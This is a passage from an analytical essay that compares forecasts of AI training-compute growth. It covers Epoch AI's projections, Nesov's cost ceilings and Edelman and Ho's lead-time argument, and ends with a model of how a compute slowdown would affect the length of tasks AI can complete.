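Carey had also used the trend to estimate when AI would pass certain milestones. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, which Carey put at about 7 million petaFLOPS-days, the median of several estimates. The trend would have reached it within 3.5 years. Seven years after Carey wrote, Grok 4 used about 5.8 million. An error of a thousandfold or more in compute therefore put the date of this milestone off by a few years, because the original trend would have reached it so soon.

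### Epoch AI's reversion dates

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's analysis with a slower trend, in which training compute doubled every six months, or grew 4x a year. Epoch assumed that growth would eventually return to its rate before the deep-learning era, when compute doubled about every 20 months, or grew 1.5x a year. The date of this slowdown depended on how quickly computing became cheaper.

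| Progress in hardware | Time for computing to become ten times cheaper | Fast growth lasts for another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Moderate | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Fast | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

Specialised chips provide about 3 of the 12 years in the moderate case and 6 of the 18 in the fast case. Epoch AI chose the weights by judgement. The slow case, with a reversion around 2030, dominates the result.

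The simulated slowdown is gradual. Growth is a weighted average of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast one is:

weight = exp(−(year − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (reversion year − 2022)²))

With a reversion in 2030, the old trend still has 93 per cent of the weight in 2025. The projection for 2025 therefore mostly extends that trend, and provides little evidence about whether the reversion dates are right.

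Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than six times the central figure and 3.6 times the upper limit. xAI released it in July, so if the projection was for the start of the year, half a year's growth would explain a factor of two, but Grok 4 would still be above the interval.

The estimate for Grok 4 relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. But estimates for two other models are also above the upper limit. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is slightly above it, and Nesov puts GPT-4.5 at perhaps 3 × 10²⁶.

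The projection was too low mainly because it started too low. Epoch AI had assumed growth of 4x a year, and the training compute of the largest models did grow at about that rate, rising about 25-fold from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Grok 4's. But working back from the projection's figure for 2025 gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2022, and GPT-4 used some 16 times that. Even after allowing for growth until its release, GPT-4 used about three times the projected compute. Epoch AI had fitted its trend to notable models in general, so the trend was likely to underestimate the largest ones.

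Epoch AI called these figures projections, not predictions, because they only showed what past trends would imply. The central figure for 2030 is 4.7 × 10²⁸, with an interval from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. Grok 4 had already reached roughly the bottom of that range. Training compute would have to grow only 2.7x a year from mid-2025 to reach the central figure by the start of 2030, so the projection could still turn out about right if growth slows.

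### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov's forecast uses the cost of building a training system instead of the cost of a training run. Somebody has to raise the money for the whole system before training can begin. A run costs much less because it uses only part of the chips' working life. Grok 4's run cost about $490 million, while a system with 100,000 of the same type of chip cost $4 billion to $5 billion to build.

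Nesov compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 chips, to the one planned at Abilene for 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones. Computing power would rise about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. The cost of the largest system was rising about 2.35x a year:

| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
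| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considered the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stopped rising, only better price-performance would remain, and growth would fall to 1.4x a year. The system of 2028 would have about 2,000 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050:

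years needed = ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6

One commenter on the essay argued from a supply-side calculation that the fall would be milder. Growth in compute per unit of chip area, in the output of AI chips, and in the largest training run's share of those chips multiplied to about 3.4x a year, close to Nesov's figure. After the boom, the share could no longer rise, but output might still grow 1.3x a year and compute per unit of area 1.2x, or about 1.55x combined. If spending stopped rising, chip designers such as Nvidia would also have to accept lower profit margins, so each dollar would buy more compute.

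Nesov replied that margins made up at most 60 per cent of a system's cost. Eliminating them would save fewer than 3 of the 22.6 years, and only once. If prices fell before 2029, the boom would be bigger and the contrast with the following years sharper.

Nesov accepted that spending would probably not stay flat for two decades. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. Similar growth after an AI boom would multiply investment by about 1.1 each year. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, compute would grow about 1.55x a year, the same rate as in the supply-side calculation. The second 2,000-fold increase would then arrive around 2045.

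Another commenter pointed to a risk in the opposite direction, that if spending on chips levelled off, chipmakers would have less money for research and price-performance might improve much more slowly than 1.4x a year. Bajarin's argument that spending on AI now funds progress in leading-edge manufacturing supports this objection. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be stronger in that case, but doubted that anyone could predict the hardware trend so far ahead from its causes.

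It is too early to judge the main forecast, but the industry has roughly reached Nesov's figure for 2026. The planned Abilene system was equivalent to 1.0 million to 1.25 million H100s, and in November 2026 Epoch AI put the largest data centre, Colossus 2, at 1.5 million. The 2028 figure looks harder to reach, because Nesov's $140 billion system would be equivalent to about 15 million H100s, while the largest site Epoch AI projects for the start of that year is equivalent to 3.7 million. Nesov thought that large enough sites might not open until 2029 to 2031, although a developer could spread a training run over several sites.

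In later posts, Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of what the essay had said the Abilene system could support. The new estimate for 2031 is 2 × 10²⁹, close to the 1.4 × 10²⁹ that the essay implies. Compute now grows about 2.9x a year until 2031, whereas in the essay its growth slows sharply after 2028.

### The same calculation with figures from 2026

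The table applies the formula to the cost of Grok 4's training run. It uses an American GDP of about $32 trillion and two growth rates, 3.5x a year for the whole cost of training and 2.5x a year for spending on hardware alone.

| Ceiling for one run | Amount | Date if cost grows 3.5x a year | Date if cost grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey's limit for a company | $20 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
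| Peak year of Apollo or the Manhattan Project, 0.4% of GDP | $130 billion | late 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Carey's limit for the US government, 1% of GDP | $320 billion | late 2030 | mid-2032 |

The dates span four years, much more than in Carey's original calculation, because costs now rise more slowly and the choice of ceiling therefore has a larger effect on the date. They also don't account for the possibility that growth will slow for another reason first, as it did after 2018.

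Carey's ceiling, the lowest, already looks doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a yearly rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. That is twice what Carey thought the largest technology companies could spend on a single run, although it covers all of Anthropic's computing. Carey based the limit on research budgets, and AI companies now also pay for compute with sales revenue and investors' money.

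Nesov's ceiling depends on revenue too. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world might earn a technology giant around $100 billion a year, which Nesov thought could support a $200 billion project every two years. Larger projects would need AI that could do a substantial share of human work. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 may already be about $100 billion, by the estimate in Mountain Top Times, so the company could reach the revenue limit for a mildly useful product before the largest system costs $140 billion.

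The industry as a whole is much closer to the limit. Epoch AI puts its capital expenditure at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, or about 3 per cent of American GDP. That spending might have to more than double every year to keep the leading developers' compute growing 4x a year. If it only doubled each year, it would still pass the British railways' peak share of GDP in about 15 months. Epoch AI considers such growth in spending feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

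## Forecasts that start from power, chips and construction times

A forecast based on a spending ceiling leaves out the time it takes to make chips and build data centres and their power supply. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that suppliers could support growth of 4x a year in training compute until 2030. A year later, two of its researchers argued that growth would soon slow because each larger project takes longer to build than the last.

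### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
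| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computer | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would run short first, then chips.

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Those chips needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that again, and runs three times as long to spread the work over more time. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

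27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. If capacity grew 15 per cent a year, it would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which other uses would take 60. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80 per cent of its share for one run, it would have 8 gigawatts, enough for the run above.

Cost was a smaller problem than time. Building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would have added about 20 per cent to the cost of the chips, rising to 40 per cent by 2030. But new transmission lines took about ten years to complete.

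In the data estimate, the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as the largest known training sets, which have about 15 trillion. A model trained efficiently on 30 times as much data also has 30 times as many parameters, so it takes 900 times the compute. Images, audio and video might triple the supply of data, which would allow runs about nine times larger still. Delays from running updates in sequence would limit only runs at least 15 times or so as large as the one Epoch AI considered feasible.

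Epoch AI also compared 4x annual growth in training compute with the fastest growth of three other technologies. Mobile phone adoption grew 2x a year from 1980 to 1987 (about 130-fold in total), solar capacity 1.5x a year from 2001 to 2010 (about 40-fold), and human genome sequencing 3.3x a year from 2008 to 2015 (about 4,300-fold). Six more years of 4x growth would multiply training compute by about 4,100. Of the three technologies, only genome sequencing grew that much. It did so largely because new machines made sequencing much cheaper, whereas growth in training compute depends heavily on rising budgets.

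### What has changed since 2024

Supply has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study. Goldman Sachs now expects American data centres to reach 90 gigawatts at the end of 2027, about three years earlier than Epoch AI assumed. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts by the last quarter of 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI had expected that much to be available for AI in the United States in 2030.

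Chips are ahead of schedule too. The 2024 study calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, so the world would need about 100 million if one developer could get a fifth of the supply. The industry had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027.

Epoch AI's study deliberately made the cautious assumption that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting at the time. Those forecasts have since risen steeply.

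Training compute would have to grow 3.8x a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. That is slower than the measured trend of 5x a year, but Nesov's latest estimate is that training compute will not reach that level until 2031.

In September 2025 Epoch AI published an update, *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind. It projected a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, using about 10 gigawatts. That is more power for less computation than in the 2024 study, mainly because the update extended the past trend in power use, while the study assumed much longer runs. The update also suggested that developers might use up publicly available human text before 2027, but that AI-generated text could replace it.

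Epoch AI now considered investment the main uncertainty. The hardware for the largest run would cost about $200 billion, the same sum Carey had taken as the US government's limit for a single run. AI developers could justify such spending if their revenue kept tripling every year. Revenue has grown faster than that so far. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

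Analysts disagree about whether power is still the tightest constraint. In December 2025 Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued that it was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) calls energy the bottleneck, but argues that America has enough electricity and that the difficulty is delivering it to data centres. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a country can have enough generating capacity while individual sites wait years for a connection.

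### Edelman and Ho's argument about lead times

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), an essay published by Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase compute about tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, and an investor who guessed too high would lose an enormous sum.

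Those returns arrive only after the developer has built the computers, trained a model and released it. Edelman and Ho use "lead time" to mean the time from planning to release. Larger projects have longer lead times because they depend on slower kinds of construction.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
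| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

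The last two rows fit the argument less well. An AI developer decides whether to order a data centre, but a company such as TSMC decides whether to build a chip factory. TSMC serves many customers and can start building before any one developer has seen its returns.

Longer lead times slow growth without stopping it. If compute investment grows by a factor of g a year, then:

years per tenfold increase = ln 10 ÷ ln g + added lead time

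Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If it took an extra year, or 3.9 years in total, growth would be 1.8x a year.

### Does a trillion-dollar cluster move to 2035?

If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2x a year, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. But growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of about 67 times, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each tenfold increase gives a delay of less than two years.

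Edelman and Ho say only that the delays accumulate with scale, which could mean several things. Near the end of the essay, they write that lead times might grow by 4 months "instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although their main estimate is a year. The table shows the results of each version, starting from $15 billion in mid-2025.

| Rule | Delay | Date of a $1 trillion cluster |
|---|---|---|
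| No added lead time | none | late 2030 |
| 4 months per tenfold increase | 0.6 years | mid-2031 |
| 8 months per tenfold increase | 1.2 years | early 2032 |
| 1 year per tenfold increase | 1.8 years | late 2032 |
| 1 year for the first tenfold increase, 2 for the next | 2.6 years | mid-2033 |
| 1 year per tenfold increase, counted from $30 million | 4.5 years | early 2035 |

Only the last version gives 2035, because it adds the whole lead time of a trillion-dollar project to the trend. But the 2.2x trend starts when OpenAI owned $15 billion of compute, and by then it had already been through 2.7 of those 4.5 tenfold increases. Adding the years for those 2.7 increases counts them twice. The stated rule therefore supports a delay to 2032 or 2033, and the smaller increments support one of about a year.

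### How spending and construction have gone since

Spending has sped up since the essay appeared. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has grown even faster. Edelman and Ho expected growth to slow from 2.2x, and both companies are well above that rate.

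This extra spending does not yet refute the forecasts. Part of it paid for higher rental prices, and yearly spending is a different measure from the value of all the compute a developer uses. Developers also planned much of 2026's new capacity one or two years earlier, so the effect of longer lead times might not show until 2027 or 2028. Edelman and Ho also said that training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers moved more of their compute from other uses to training.

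Anthropic's expansion is better evidence against the premise that investors wait for returns. In November 2025 the company announced $50 billion of American infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of loans for the expansion, many arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. About $15 billion of that was for data centres at five sites where construction had not begun.

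The lenders protected themselves. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for computing equipment. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt. Lenders also release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, but the stages follow equipment deliveries, not returns from a finished model. Investors were willing to fund the next expansion early if a richer company took much of the risk.

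Investors also saw evidence of demand sooner than the argument assumes, because a developer's existing models earn money while its next data centre is under construction. In 2026 they could watch revenue rise month by month. If revenue growth slowed, the loans would be much harder to arrange.

### Ways to shorten construction

Edelman and Ho anticipated several objections. The most obvious was that xAI completed its Colossus project in 122 days, when a project of that scale typically took about two years. Colossus used an existing building, but later sites have also been quick. Colossus 2 had no computing power in February 2025 and is now the largest site, according to Epoch AI's records.

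Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be running in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that it would be running at the start of 2028, about three years after construction began.

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI measures these times from when satellite images or permits first show land clearing or construction. They exclude the earlier search for land and power and the later training of a model, so they are shorter than lead times as Edelman and Ho define them.

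Building several sites at once may matter more than building each one quickly. A developer that starts ten sites together gets ten times the capacity in the time it takes to build one. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, work has started at seven American sites for OpenAI, and Anthropic's five new data centres come from several developers with their own land, permits and grid connections. The limits then come from whatever the sites share, such as memory chips, transformers and lenders. This approach also works only while investors are willing to fund several projects before the first one earns a return.

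A government could shorten lead times by paying in advance for what Edelman and Ho call an "AI Manhattan Project". It could also speed up permits. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A developer can start on permits before it has the money to build. Extra money can help less with shortages of turbines or skilled workers. Edelman and Ho note that there is little evidence on how much extra spending shortens lead times.

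### Could AI speed up its own supply?

AI might also shorten the lead times for expanding compute. Edelman and Ho mention robots that build faster and AI systems that improve a project's design, though they call both ideas very speculative. If either worked, each expansion would make the next one quicker, and lead times might stop growing or even fall.

How much time AI could save depends on which parts of a project it can speed up. Amdahl's law applies the same reasoning to parallel programs. If design and paperwork take a quarter of a two-year project and construction takes the rest, AI that did the design and paperwork instantly would save only six months. To save more, it would have to speed up construction too.

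Removing these delays would probably take large numbers of robots, and manufacturing them would involve the same kinds of delay. Epoch AI's April 2026 report on robot production examines factory construction times and the supply of components. A robot factory would take time to build, but later projects could all use the robots it produced.

Economic models that leave out construction delays can produce extreme results. One such model, GATE, does not explicitly include the time it takes to build things one after another. In GATE, it would already be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI, a result that Edelman and Ho consider dubious.

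AI could speed up progress without new construction by finding better training methods, which would let developers get more from the chips they already have. Epoch AI names substantial automation of AI research as one way progress could outpace its projections. Better training methods would not make compute grow faster, but they would make a slowdown in compute matter less. How much less depends on whether research can speed up without more chips for experiments.

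### What slower growth in compute would do to AI capabilities

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that AI compute cannot keep growing at its past rate. They forecast METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of algorithms soon settles into steady growth as well. Expressed as logarithmic rates, so that going from 4x a year to 2x is a fall of half, the result is:

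growth in task length = e × (1 + k) × growth in research compute

Research compute covers both training and experiments, and the formula assumes that each keeps a constant share. The number e is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same. The number k is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute.

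Whitfill and colleagues put e at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for k at OpenAI. With those values, if training compute grows tenfold and algorithms stay the same, AI can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. If research compute as a whole grows tenfold and algorithms improve with it, AI can complete tasks about 7.7 times as long.

Task length and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this is possible only if e is constant. The growth rate of task length is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too.

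Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in task length within each combination of family and benchmark. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute, the figure rose to 95 per cent.

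The fit is good, but the test is narrow. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the task lengths from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The test also doesn't examine whether better algorithms require more compute, which is the more controversial half of the model.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

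The largest models in the test gained slightly less from extra compute than a straight-line trend would predict. If this effect is real, delays would be longer, with the delay for one-week tasks rising from two years to seven.

The same formula can be applied to Edelman and Ho's slowdown. If price-performance improves 1.49x a year and growth in investment falls from 2.2x to 1.8x a year, growth in compute falls from 3.3x to 2.7x a year. Task length would then double every 8.4 months instead of every seven, a much smaller effect than in the forecast based on OpenAI's projections.

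All of these results assume that compute, not the number or skill of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving the growth in compute would then cut growth in task length by about 45 per cent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could matter much more, because they could far outnumber the people a developer could hire. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI faster and faster without additional hardware.

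Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has argued that limited compute would not necessarily prevent a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research. Epoch AI cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as a forecast that includes such a loop. Epoch AI's projections assume that algorithms and compute improve together, but it finds rapid automation of AI research hard to rule out.

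Strict proportionality also fits poorly with the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute. Growth in compute for experiments might explain the acceleration, since Anthropic's total spending on compute has risen quickly. If it doesn't, something besides compute has sped up progress.

Faster progress could also bring AI to a given task length before a slowdown begins. METR estimated a task length of 12 hours in February 2026. If that kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, around the middle of 2027. Starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's interval, it would reach 167 hours in late 2027, still before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins.
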